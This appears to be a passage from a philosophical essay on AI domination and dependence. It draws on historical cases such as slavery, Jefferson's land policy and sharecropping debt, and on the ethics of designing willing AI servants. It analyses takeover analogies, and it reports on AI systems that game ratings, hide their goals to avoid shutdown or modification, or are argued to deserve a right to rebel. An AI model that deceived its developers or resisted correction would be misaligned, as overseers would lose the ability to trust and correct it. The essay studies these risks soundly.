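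The comparison also seems a good answer to Sparrow's doubt about agency. Most people who believe in a perfectly good God think that God can't want to do evil, but still regard God as an agent. Luck adds an ordinary example. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he denies that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by endless luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A superintelligence that could never act against people's interests would let them do it, while one that could act against those interests would stop them. Luck thinks the second system is obviously better. He concludes that we should want what he calls optimal freedom, as much freedom as possible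 while still allowing someone to interfere for the right reasons.

Luck supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on children. Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives, because removing it would also destroy the intimacy and care that children need. But she wants parents to dominate their children as little as possible. Luck uses her work only to argue that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

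The alien example proves less than Luck needs. It shows that someone should be able to stop people from killing others. Most republicans already accept this, since they want police and courts, but they also want the public to be able to hold the police to account. The superintelligence would answer to nobody, and its power would extend equally to people who weren't threatening anyone.

God is also good by definition, while an AI system's goodness would depend on how well its developers did their job. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold this power. His reply weakens Sparrow's claim that the best case would be bad, but gives little reason to expect that case. Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state without domination.

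### Whether welfare matters more than this kind of freedom

Someone could accept every step of Sparrow's argument and still want a friendly superintelligence. If it cured most diseases and ended poverty, many people would think those benefits were worth living at its mercy, especially if it never used its power against them. People who are very ill may feel this most strongly, since they already live at the mercy of a disease that is harming them.

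Sparrow says there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but that they should see this as "threat rather than promise", and that the benefits would need to be spectacular. Patients accept something similar when they let a surgeon put them to sleep, but they choose the surgeon and wake up a few hours later, still protected by the law. People might be able to choose only once whether to hand control to a superintelligence, and they would be choosing for everyone born afterwards.

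Part of this disagreement could not be settled by experiment, because it would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the system would behave. If the system never interfered wrongly, and people trusted it so completely that they never flattered it or worried about it, Sparrow would still call them unfree. Someone who agrees with Carter that power matters mainly because its holder might use it would say they had lost almost nothing.

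A superintelligence that valued people's independence could at least end their dependence on it. It could teach them to grow their own food, treat their own illnesses and run their own power stations, until they would lose little if it left. But it would still dominate them for as long as it could come back and interfere. Children who leave home don't have this problem for long, because they soon become about as capable as their parents and the law protects them both. People who stopped depending on a superintelligence would still live alongside an agent far more capable than they are.

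## Historical cases in which the strong kept the weak dependent

Slaveholders, governments and landlords have often kept other people dependent on purpose, and some wrote down their reasons. In the first four cases, the stronger party controlled the laws, money or weapons, but its people were no cleverer than those they kept dependent. In the fifth, capable ministers governed for monarchs who were legally their masters.

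### Slavery in the American South

Slaveholders wanted labour, above all for cotton, and by 1860 they held nearly four million people. Enslaved people could leave only by escaping, and most who tried risked being captured and then whipped or sold. Southern legislatures passed laws to keep escape a poor alternative to staying.

ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, reprints an 1830 act that forbade teaching enslaved people to read or write. The legislators explained that such teaching tended to "excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and lead to rebellion. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200 or prison, a free Black teacher 20 to 39 lashes, and an enslaved teacher 39. The act still allowed the teaching of arithmetic, which made an enslaved carpenter worth more to an owner and was little help in forging a travel pass.

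The ban on teaching slaves to read applied to owners too, perhaps because legislators didn't trust them to refrain voluntarily. Suppose a literate slave would earn an owner an extra $50 a year, but would raise the expected cost of a revolt by $1 for each of 100 neighbouring owners. The owner would gain by teaching the slave, but the owners as a group would lose.

Some slaveholders thought the danger of teaching enslaved people to read and write was exaggerated. In *The Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848), the judge John Belton O'Neall attributed his state's 1834 ban to a burst of anger at outsiders who meddled with slavery, and he hoped the state would repeal it.

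Legislatures also limited the legal way out of slavery. From 1782, Virginia let owners free people by deed or will. *The Virginia Manumission Act, 1782* puts the number freed by 1806 at about 20,000, in a state with almost 300,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 400,000 in 1810. In 1806 the legislature ordered anyone freed from then on to leave the state within a year or face re-enslavement. According to Monticello's *Living Free in Virginia*, owners then freed very few people, even though the state didn't enforce the rule methodically.

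*To Live and Die in the Land of their Nativity* explains the rule as a reaction to white anxiety about the growing free Black population. Freedom now meant leaving one's family, so a person offered it could reasonably hesitate. Between 1856 and the Civil War, seven states passed laws that let free Black people choose to become slaves. Some of them had enslaved husbands or wives and feared expulsion.

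The rule also restricted owners. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1814 that the law did not let owners free their slaves, and he had to ask the legislature for an exception when he freed five men in his will. His complaint was partly an excuse, because Virginia had allowed him to free people without exiling them for 24 years, and he had freed hardly any.

Slavery was still profitable in 1860, and slaveholders went to war to keep it. It ended only after the Union won the war, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Most freed people received no land, so many farmed other people's land for a share of the crop, often in debt to the landowner.

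### Native nations and the United States

The United States wanted Native nations' land more than their labor. In *To Governor William H. Harrison*, a private 1803 letter to the governor of Indiana Territory, Jefferson explained how to get it without a war. Game was becoming scarce, so the government would encourage Native families to take up farming. He expected that they would then need less forest and be willing to sell it. To speed this up, Jefferson would expand the government's trading houses, where he hoped "good and influential individuals" would buy more than they could afford. He had noticed that people who owed more than they could pay became willing to settle the debt with land.

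The trading houses would sell goods at cost. Private traders needed a profit, so they would have to leave, and Native customers would lose their other suppliers. The customers would have no reason to take offence, because they would pay less. The policy was also cheap, since the government gave up only the profit.

Jefferson also worried that France would give Native nations another alternative to dealing with the United States. He expected French troops to occupy New Orleans, and thought Native nations would refuse to sell land if they hoped for French protection. He therefore told Harrison to get whatever land he could quickly. About two months later, France agreed to sell Louisiana to the United States.

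Jefferson described all this as affectionate and good for both sides. He said the happiest outcome for Native people would be to become American citizens, and the alternative was to move beyond the Mississippi. If a tribe went to war, he wanted to seize its whole country as an example to others. He told Harrison to keep the letter secret, especially from Native people. The historian Michael Oberg thinks the letter captures Jefferson's Indian policy better than almost any other.

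Jefferson's letter shows only what he planned, but debt did help to transfer land. In an 1805 treaty, the Choctaw gave up several million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went towards their debts to traders and claims for damaged property. They owed most of the debt to a private firm, so the government's own trading houses may have mattered less than Jefferson hoped.

Taking up farming didn't protect Native people from removal. Jefferson had presented it as a way for them to stay, and by the 1830s many Cherokee had farms, and the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. But settlers wanted the farms too, and the federal government forced the Cherokee west, along with most of the Choctaw and other south-eastern nations.

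On the Great Plains, people could use bison to feed, clothe and house themselves without relying on the United States. Hunters killed almost all of the animals in little more than a decade, during the 1870s and early 1880s. Most hunters wanted hides to sell, and federal officials didn't need to organise the slaughter to benefit from it. In 1873 Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote that he wouldn't much regret losing the bison, because it would hurry Plains people into farming. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the bison, but President Grant let it lapse.

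The economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones compared nations that had relied on bison with nations that hadn't. Bison-reliant people had been among the tallest in the world, but the generations born after the bison were slaughtered lost their whole height advantage. In the early 20th century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations, and their income per person has remained about 25 percent lower. Feir and her colleagues found that poor access to credit had made it harder for people to move or take up new work. Wars and confinement to reservations hit many of these nations at about the same time, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the gap the loss of the bison caused.

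This dependence has only partly ended. Since 1975, Native nations have been able to run federal programmes themselves, but the government still pays for many of them.

### Germany and south-eastern Europe

Nazi Germany traded with south-eastern Europe to get food, raw materials and political influence. Hirschman used this trade as a main example in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, where he distinguished two ways trade gives a country power. It supplies useful goods, such as oil for an army, and it makes other countries afraid of losing the trade. He called the second the influence effect.

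His figures for Bulgaria show how unequal this fear could be. In 1938 Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports. The same trade made up about 1.5 percent of Germany's imports and 1.1 percent of its exports. If it had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new buyers for more than half of its exports, while Germany would have lost very little.

Germany was short of foreign currency, so it paid in credits that sellers could spend only on German goods. It often offered more than the world price, and it encouraged crops, such as soya beans, that were harder to sell elsewhere. Hirschman pointed out that exporters who profited from this trade would press their own governments to stay on good terms with Germany.

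Suppose Germany pays growers 120 a year for tobacco they could sell elsewhere for 100. They would lose 20 if Germany stopped buying. After Germany has paid that extra 20 a year for a few years, the other buyers have found new suppliers, and the growers could get only 70 elsewhere. They would now lose 50 if Germany stopped buying, so Germany could cut its price to 80 without losing them.

Whether Germany created this dependence is less certain. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl, 2001) used Germany's secret foreign exchange records for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to rely on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. After Ritschl's adjustments, the regional pattern of trade looked similar to that of 1913. Bulgaria might therefore have depended heavily on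 Germany even if the German government had had no interest in controlling it.

Germany gained influence in southeastern Europe through cooperation as well as threats. Stephen Gross describes in *Export Empire* how German businessmen and academics built up this influence from 1918 through trade fairs, chambers of commerce and educational exchanges, with willing partners in the region.

Dependence on German trade didn't guarantee obedience. In March 1941 Yugoslavia's government joined Germany's alliance, and army officers overthrew it two days later. Germany invaded the following month. Germany's defeat ended its hold on the region, but Bulgaria and Romania soon depended on the Soviet Union instead. The economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in 2026 that Hirschman's ideas have returned to prominence as governments again use trade for strategic advantage.

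### Debt between landlords and tenants

The economist Amit Bhaduri studied 26 villages in West Bengal in 1970. According to Alice Thorner's summary in *Semi-feodalism or capitalism*, tenants paid their landlord a share of the crop, and when their share ran out they borrowed grain from him to eat. The landlord charged 25 to 200 percent interest on loans of about four months. The tenants had no other lender and couldn't move away until they had repaid him.

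Bhaduri argued in 1973 that such landlords would block better seed or irrigation, because a tenant with more grain would borrow less. Suppose a harvest is 100 and the tenant keeps half. He owes 25 from last season at 60 percent interest, so he repays 40 and has 10 left. His family eats 30 plus half of whatever he has left, 35 in all, so he borrows 25 again. The landlord collects 50 in rent and 15 in interest.

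Better seed now raises the harvest to 110. The tenant can pay off some of his debt, which eventually settles at 12.5. His family eats 47.5 instead of 35. The landlord gets 55 in rent but only 7.5 in interest, so his income falls from 65 to 62.5.

More generally, call the harvest X, the tenant's share a, the interest rate i, and the part of any extra grain that his family eats b. If the family eats A when he has nothing left, his debt D settles at:

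D = (A − (1 − b)aX) / (b − i(1 − b))

Each extra unit of harvest brings the landlord 1 − a in rent, but lowers D and therefore his interest. He loses overall when:

i > (1 − a)b / (1 − b)

With a and b both at one half, he loses if interest is above 50 percent. At 40 percent, he would gain from the better seed. (Above 100 percent, the debt never settles. It either disappears or grows until the tenant is ruined.)

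Even at 60 percent, the landlord is better off for the first seven harvests, while the tenant is paying off the debt, and loses only in the long run. In this example, he should refuse the seed only if his discount factor is above about 0.94 per harvest. As with Garicano and Rayo's expert, the more patient the stronger party is, the more reason it has to hold the weaker one back.

Critics of Bhaduri usually reply that a landlord strong enough to block the seed could instead allow it and take the gain. If he cuts the tenant's share from 50 percent to about 45.5 percent, the tenant still gets 50 units of grain, and eats and owes as much as before. The landlord now collects 75 units, 10 more than before. Nirmal Chandra made this point in 1974, and added that landowners in West Bengal had often helped to pay for improvements on their tenants' land.

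Braverman and Stiglitz (1986), in *Landlords, Tenants and Technological Innovations*, explain why economists usually dismissed the idea that landlords block progress. A landlord without competitors can push tenants down to subsistence and keep anything extra they produce. A landlord with competitors also gains by adopting an improvement first, even if landlords as a group end up worse off. T. N. Srinivasan raised a different objection, that better-off tenants might want to borrow more.

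But Braverman and Stiglitz also found cases where the usual reply fails. Suppose a tenant gets half the crop and would give up 15 units of grain to work half-time instead of full-time:

| | Crop from half-time work | Crop from full-time work | What the tenant does | Landlord's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 100 | Works full-time | 50 |
| New method | 80 | 101 | Works half-time | 40 |

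The new method yields more for any given amount of work. But full-time work now brings the tenant only 10.5 extra units, so he stops working full time. If the landlord cuts the tenant's share until the tenant is as well off as before, the landlord gets 45, less than the original 50, so he would rather keep the old method. A fixed rent would solve this problem, but it would also make the tenant bear the whole loss in a bad year. Landlords may also resist improvements if custom stops them from changing the tenant's share.

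Some landlords may have cared more about control than income. Pradhan Prasad surveyed over 2,000 households in Bihar and found that larger landowners made less use of the irrigation available to them. He argued that creditors lent to the poorest borrowers mainly to keep control over them, and didn't expect them ever to repay in full. This supports Bhaduri's account better than the interest payments do, although a landlord who wanted control could also have kept it by cutting the tenant's share.

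By the time Thorner reviewed the debate, most participants accepted that capitalist farming was spreading in India despite sharecropping and high interest. In West Bengal, a left-wing government elected in 1977 registered sharecroppers and protected them from eviction, which gave them a better alternative to accepting whatever the landlord offered. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak later credited this reform with roughly a quarter of the subsequent growth in the state's farm productivity. Such successes may be unusual in ordinary times. Bell (1990) argues in *Reforming Property Rights in Land and Tenancy* that land reforms have mattered much more when they followed defeat in war, revolution or national liberation.

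### Ministers who ruled for monarchs

In the cases so far, the stronger party also had the law on its side. An AI system starts out as a servant, and in this way it is more like a minister who is better at governing than the monarch.

By the early eighth century, the Frankish kings had lost most of their power to their chief ministers, the mayors of the palace. Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne, described the last of these kings as having little more than a title, long hair, an allowance from the mayor and one small estate. When ambassadors came, the king gave the answers he had been taught. (Einhard worked for the family that replaced these kings, so he had a reason to make them look useless.)

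The Frankish mayors of the palace already had the army and the money, but they still needed a king to give them legitimacy. Charles Martel left the throne empty in his last years, but his sons faced revolts and made Childeric III king in 743. Eight years later one of them, Pepin, got the Pope's approval to become king himself. He no longer needed Childeric for legitimacy and sent him to a monastery.

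In Japan, from the ninth century, the Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors, put the resulting children on the throne and ruled as their regents. The family's hold weakened after 1068, when an emperor whose mother wasn't a Fujiwara took the throne. Much later, the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, controlled the court's income and contacts, and in 1615 they issued a code telling the emperor to devote himself to learning. They paid for the court and guarded it for over 250 years. Because they had kept the emperor legitimate as well as weak, rival lords were able to rally around him and overthrow them in 1868.

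*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses monarchs as an example of rulers who kept a right they could no longer exercise. English history fits this less well than people often suppose, because its kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. This history is more like a violent takeover in one place followed by surrender elsewhere.

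The Frankish and Japanese cases are closer to a gradual loss of control, but the mayors and shoguns both ran the government and commanded armies. An AI system that handles an organisation's paperwork would have a minister's knowledge but command no soldiers. Its position would be stronger if it also ran the organisation's security.

### Labour, land and conquest

The clearest comparison is Mississippi in the 1830s, where the federal government removed most of the Choctaw and planters brought enslaved people to grow cotton on the same land. White Americans had far more power than either group, and many of them looked down on both. They wanted the Choctaw's land and so drove them out, but they wanted enslaved people's labour and so hunted down anyone who ran away.

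In the fur trade, traders needed Native hunters to supply furs, so they gave them guns and goods on credit and wanted them to stay. Once settlers wanted the land for farming, the hunters were in the way. The superintelligence Thompson describes would act in much the same way. It would tax people who produce something it wants, but would have no reason to keep those who merely occupy something it wants.

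Virginia's 1806 law drove out freed people who could have worked, but it also helped slaveholders keep labour, because they feared that free Black neighbours would make enslaved people harder to hold. Wanting land did not always lead the strong to drive people out. The Kaskaskia had shrunk to a few families, and Jefferson proposed to buy their country by giving each family good farmland and a permanent income. He noted that this would be a small price.

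These cases can't show how often stronger parties keep others dependent, because they are well known partly because people behaved badly. A list that included colonies that gained independence peacefully, or ordinary schools, would look more hopeful.

People who write about AI draw the comparison with conquest especially often. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has compared people facing a superintelligence to people with sticks facing people with guns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has used the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque to argue that a small group with modest advantages can quickly take over a large region.

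One objection is that better weapons alone don't explain these conquests. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell, and disease eventually killed far more people in the Americas than guns did. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies. The objection weakens the comparison with Mexico and Peru, but not with Afonso, who seized Indian Ocean ports from people already used to the same diseases as the Portuguese.

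According to the same objection, conquerors came because land and wealth were scarce, whereas an AI system does not want resources and does nothing until prompted. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but it is less true of an agent working on a long task, which may need more computing power and electricity to finish it. The settlers likewise wanted Cherokee farms as a means to something else, because the fields were good for growing cotton.

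## Who sets whose goals, and where the historical comparisons fail

Planters, settlers and landlords all dealt with people whose goals they hadn't chosen. AI developers are in a different position, because the training that makes a system useful also shapes what it aims at. This suggests an argument against comparing AI systems to slaves or conquered peoples:

1. Masters and empires could not design their subjects' goals.
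2. They therefore relied on force, watching and dependence.
3. Developers do shape an AI system's goals.
4. So the history of masters and subjects does not predict how AI systems will behave under human power.

Step 2 is about how masters behave, so the conclusion about how subjects behave requires another premise, that subjects resisted because they had goals their masters hadn't given them. This premise seems right. Many people who escaped slavery wanted to be free or to rejoin relatives an owner had sold, and no owner had wanted them to have either goal.

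Someone who accepts this conclusion should stop citing slave revolts as evidence that AI systems will rebel, but the conclusion provides no evidence that they won't.

### How far masters shaped their subjects

Step 1 is too strong, because masters did try to change what people wanted, and sometimes partly succeeded. Many slaveholders let missionaries teach enslaved people that God wanted them to obey. Christianity spread, but many enslaved people were more interested in how Moses led slaves out of Egypt than in lessons about obedience. Nat Turner, a preacher, led a bloody revolt in Virginia in 1831, believing God had called him to do it.

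The United States tried harder to change what Native children valued. From 1879 the Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania took them far from home, cut their hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. The school changed many of them for life. But Luther Standing Bear, one of its first pupils, later published a book defending the Lakota way of life.

The Ottoman sultans probably came closest to designing their servants. They took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and raised many of them as soldiers called janissaries, who had no other family to be loyal to. For generations they were some of the best troops in Europe. They also came to care about the privileges of their own corps. In 1622 they overthrew Sultan Osman II, who was said to be planning to replace them, and the rebels killed him. (By then, many janissaries had joined in other ways.)

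Upbringing can therefore change a great deal, but it works on people who already want food, rest, company and some control over their lives.

Duffield (2026), in *At the end of the day, my slaves are just a tool*, writes as an ancient Babylonian slave owner. The narrator has noticed that his slaves never suggest a faster way to reap grain, and he knows this is because he would make them sow twice as much if they reaped twice as fast. He still thinks that they don't care about freedom and that those who run away are briefly mad. Duffield never mentions AI, though the title echoes what people often say about it.

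In an online discussion of the piece, one reader wondered how to test the comparison with AI. They pointed out that enslaved people had long-term goals formed by innate drives and by an upbringing that other people could understand. Developers first train an AI system to predict text, then use ratings to turn it into a helpful assistant, then reward it for completing tasks. The reader concluded that such a system might turn against people in circumstances very different from those that provoke humans, or might never do so if people gave it the right goals and lived by them.

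This supports the argument's conclusion, but it isn't very reassuring. The Babylonian could have worked out what his slaves wanted by asking himself what he would want in their place, but a developer can't rely on that method with an AI system.

### What training leaves open

Step 3 is true, but shaping a system's goals is different from choosing them. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Two assistants might give equally helpful answers throughout training, one because it wants to help and the other because it wants high ratings. Raters would score them the same. The difference might show only later, when the second assistant found a way to get high ratings without helping anyone.

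Developers have far more control over an AI system than a boarding school has over its pupils. They can start over, change the training material and test the system in thousands of invented situations. But they still mostly select for what they can observe. The reader who questioned the slave comparison mentioned a scenario that contrasts the methods of 2026 with those of 2038, by which time developers have learned to program goals directly into an AI system.

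If training leaves a system with a goal nobody intended, the historical comparison becomes more useful again. *Consider granting AIs freedom* points out that such a system, without legal freedoms, is at the mercy of whoever controls it. It then has a reason to pretend to share their goals, since they might shut it down or modify it if they found out otherwise. Enslaved people often hid their opinions from their owners for much the same reason. The post argues that legal rights would encourage such systems to negotiate openly, though this would work only if they expected to gain more from negotiation than from deception.

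The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose training went as planned. Developers can't yet reliably tell which systems those are.

### Dogs and wolves

People have shaped dogs' behaviour by breeding them for thousands of years, yet some well-known experiments seem to show that dogs are quite dependent on people. We might expect dogs to be fairly independent if the ability to shape a weaker party's goals made dependence unnecessary.

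In *A simple reason for a big difference* (2003), Miklósi and colleagues taught a simple task to dogs and wolves that were used to people. They then made the task impossible. The dogs looked at the person nearby, but the wolves didn't. Researchers have often interpreted this look as a request for help and a result of domestication.

Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues, in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, repeated the test in 2017 with 15 wolves and 44 dogs. Fourteen of the dogs had grown up the same way as the wolves, 19 were pets in Vienna, and 11 lived on the streets in India. Each animal turned over a container three times to get food. The researchers then screwed the container down and gave the animal three minutes.

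All 44 dogs and 11 of the 15 wolves looked back at a person. Three of the other four wolves spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds working on the container, which left hardly any time to look at anyone. Wolves generally kept trying for longer than dogs. Among the animals that looked back, persistence was a better explanation than species for how soon, how long and how often they looked. The Indian street dogs, which had much less experience of people helping them, looked back about as much as the pets.

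Wolves were also more persistent than pet dogs, even with nobody there to help, in an earlier test by Monique Udell, described in Discover's *Dogs Are Poor Problem-Solvers, And It's Our Fault*. Udell gave 10 pet dogs, 10 shelter dogs and 10 wolves a puzzle box that an eight-week-old puppy had opened. But *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task* (Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2018) points out that owners may have taught the pet dogs not to break into bins and kitchen drawers.

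Rao and colleagues therefore compared 17 dogs and 12 wolves that people had raised in the same way. They left each animal alone with a ball or pipe containing meat it couldn't get out. The wolves again tried for longer. Rao and colleagues think this is most likely because the two species feed themselves differently. More than half of wolves' hunts fail, so wolves have to keep trying, while dogs evolved mainly as scavengers of human refuse.

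A dog that looks back at its owner when faced with an impossible task may be asking for help, or it may have given up. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, warn that researchers may have read too much into the look. Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer (2022), in *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, modified the test to try to separate the two explanations.

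If the scavenging explanation is right, nobody had to breed dogs for their tendency to seek help. Persistence became less useful once dogs lived near people's rubbish, because those that gave up early could still eat. They may have come to depend on people before anyone deliberately shaped their goals.

Dogs also count against step 2. Breeding has made them much easier to live with than wolves, but owners still use the old methods of control, such as leads, fences and locked cupboards.

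### Whether a party that could reshape goals would need dependence

A stronger party might keep a weaker party's outside option low even after finding a way to make it want to stay, because the stronger party may not know whether that has worked. Suppose A gains 20 a year from B and spends 5 a year keeping B's outside option low enough that B stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth 200 and the cost is 50. A now finds a way to make B want to stay. If A knew that it had worked, it could stop spending the 5.

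But if A can't tell whether it worked, stopping puts the 200 at risk, so A should keep paying if the chance of failure is above one in four. If B could also do 1,800 of damage after leaving, A could lose 2,000, and it should keep paying if that chance is above one in 40.

An AI developer can train a system to share the company's goals and still monitor it, limit what it can reach and keep the power to shut it down. The developer needs such methods because it can't be sure that its training worked, whereas planters needed them because they couldn't design people's goals at all.

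If the stronger party could reshape the weaker one's goals perfectly, it could safely teach the weaker one everything. The expert in Garicano and Rayo's model teaches slowly only because the novice would leave once he knew enough. If she could make him want only to work for her, she could teach him everything on the first day and keep all his output forever. At 5 percent interest, this would be worth 20 years of full output to her, compared with about 7.4 years' worth from teaching him slowly.

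The novice would then be as skilled as his teacher and could run his own business, but he would hate to leave. If dependence is measured by how much more he values staying than leaving, he would be more dependent than ever. Emerson's principle implies the same, because the novice now badly wants something that only his teacher can give him. Reshaping someone's goals can therefore make them dependent. Teaching them to manage alone would do little to free them, because they wouldn't want to use what they had learned.

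### If AI systems become the stronger party

If AI systems became more powerful than people, they wouldn't have designed people's goals, which come from evolution, families and societies. Step 1 would therefore be true of the AI systems, at least at first. If they wanted people to work for them, cooperate with them or just not switch them off, they could have the same motive to keep people dependent that masters had. The routing system from the earlier example doesn't need to change what the port's managers want, as long as they can't run the port without it.

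A system might also try to change what people want. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems shift their users' preferences. A superintelligence might be far better at changing preferences than any boarding school, and it could be patient enough to focus on children.

The comparison with masters also fails because people would have helped design the goals of the agent that now had power over them, whereas no enslaved people trained their owners from birth.

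| Stronger party | Weaker party | How far the stronger has shaped the weaker's goals | How far the weaker has shaped the stronger's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholders | Enslaved people | Partly, by punishment, religion and upbringing | Very little |
| Parents | Young children | Partly, by upbringing | Partly, because caring for a child changes what parents want |
| Dog owners | Dogs | A lot, by breeding and training | A little, because owners grow fond of them |
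| AI developers today | AI systems | A lot, by training, with some unintended results | A little, through what the systems write and advise |
| Possible future AI systems | People | Not at first, but perhaps later by persuasion | A lot, by training them while people were still stronger |

The nearest historical cases are probably tutors of future rulers. The philosopher Seneca taught the young Nero and wrote him an essay in praise of mercy. In AD 65, as emperor, Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself. AI developers have more influence than Seneca did, because they start from scratch and choose most of what a system learns. But Seneca was teaching another human, and he could draw on his own boyhood to understand his pupil.

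Very few people do this training, and everyone else would have to live with the results. C. S. Lewis warned in 1943 that if one generation learned to fix the values of all later ones, a few people would rule everyone who came after them. If a company trained a future superintelligence to share the company's goals, most people would be like subjects of an emperor whose tutor somebody else had chosen.

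### Ants that align humans

Even if people could give a superintelligence exactly the goals they chose, they might not know what to choose. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have set humans' goals, so that humans must do what the ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He assumes that this is technically possible and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result.

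He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants:

1. The humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease. When colonies start dying, they have no idea what to do.
2. The humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies. Some ants get eaten before the humans can strike.
3. The humans can study whatever they like in their spare time. They identify a fungus that is killing the ants, but go on building bridges as before.
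4. The humans can only give the ants information. The ants can learn where food is, but nobody can explain infectious disease to them.
5. The humans can act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal.
6. The humans can do anything except change the anthill and the rest of the ants' surroundings. They fill other planets with people working to keep the ants safe, and the ants don't know what a planet is.
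7. A council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It puts some ants on spaceships travelling at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree about whether ants would want this.

The second memoir shows the usual worry about a badly chosen reward, but here the ants could never have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. By contrast, people often discuss AI systems that turn everything into paperclips as if someone should have foreseen the outcome.

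Most of the other memoirs show that restricting the stronger party to what the weaker one understands also limits how much it can help. Letting it do more means trusting its interpretation. Conitzer points out that if the council decided just to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting more on its own views about what is good for ants than on anything the ants had asked for.

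The ants also stay dependent in every memoir. In the fourth, they come closest to being taught to manage alone, but the teaching fails because ants can't learn what they would need to know. In the sixth, they depend on humans for protection against volcanoes and meteorites without knowing it. Even a superintelligence that wanted people to be independent could find that they can't learn what they would need to know, as Hinton's remark about rats and prime numbers suggests.

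Conitzer admits that the comparison is "very much broken" in some ways. Ants couldn't really set humans' goals, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. He thinks these differences don't matter to the question of what success would look like. He doesn't claim that the memoirs cover every possibility or that the problem is hopeless, and he takes no position on whether AI systems ought to serve people.

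Conitzer concludes that many current methods would fall short for an AI system as far above people as people are above ants. Those methods may still be valuable for a system that is dangerous because it is fast or very good at engineering, but that understands the world no better than people do. They may also be valuable for a system only somewhat cleverer than people, who could still weigh in on its decisions with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that AI will stop at that level. As some evidence that people have limits, he notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it.

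People could judge much of what a superintelligence did by its results, an advantage over ants that the memoirs leave out. Someone who can't explain how a medicine works can still see from a trial that fewer of the treated patients died. This works less well if the system controls the measurements, or if the most important results take a century to appear.

### Whether to design willing servants

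Some philosophers think it would be wrong to give AI systems the goal of serving people, even if it worked perfectly. Their objection applies only to systems that matter morally for their own sake, as people do, and nobody knows whether any AI system will.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building artificial people designed to want to do jobs that humans dislike. His example is a robot that gets intense pleasure from the look and smell of clean laundry. Petersen agrees that slavery is wrong, but he thinks slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and this robot wants to do the laundry. He also thinks it would be wrong to make an existing person servile. AISafety.info's *Isn’t it immoral to control and impose our values on AI?* similarly argues that giving a new AI system its values doesn't override any will it already had. It compares this to parents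 teaching their children values.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers a servant that is as clever as a human, enjoys its work, can leave at any time and never has to do anything wrong. Bales still thinks creating it would damage its autonomy, its ability to govern itself. It vacuums only because someone else wants a clean room, and all its other wants depend on other people's wishes in the same way. Its makers also created it as a tool for their own purposes.

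Petersen compares such servants to retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that labradors have many desires of their own. They often want to fetch more than their owners want them to, which also suggests that breeding does not set goals very precisely.

A defender could say that the servant has no complaint, because it would otherwise not exist. Bales answers with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The couple act wrongly even if the child would rather live as a slave than never have lived.

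In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects that a willing servant lacks self-respect. His main example is Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He writes that planters in the American South "could only have hoped to own so perfect a slave". He thinks an AI system with the moral standing of a person should be able to reject its designers' values, and to rebel if people treat it badly enough. He says that someone might admirably die to save a child's life but shouldn't have to die to save the child's left hand. He would allow people to create one safe and obedient AI person if that were the only way to save humanity, and he has no objection to obedient systems that aren't persons.

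If developers followed Schwitzgebel's advice and deliberately created AI beings that resist mistreatment as people do, the history of masters and subjects would become a better guide to AI.

The reply that nobody's will is overridden is strongest when a system gets all its goals at once. Developers now train systems in several stages, and AISafety.info accepts that this may complicate things. Bales notes that changing a system's desires partway through training might amount to brainwashing, but sets this problem aside. If a half-trained system already wants something, Petersen too should object to replacing that desire with a wish to serve.

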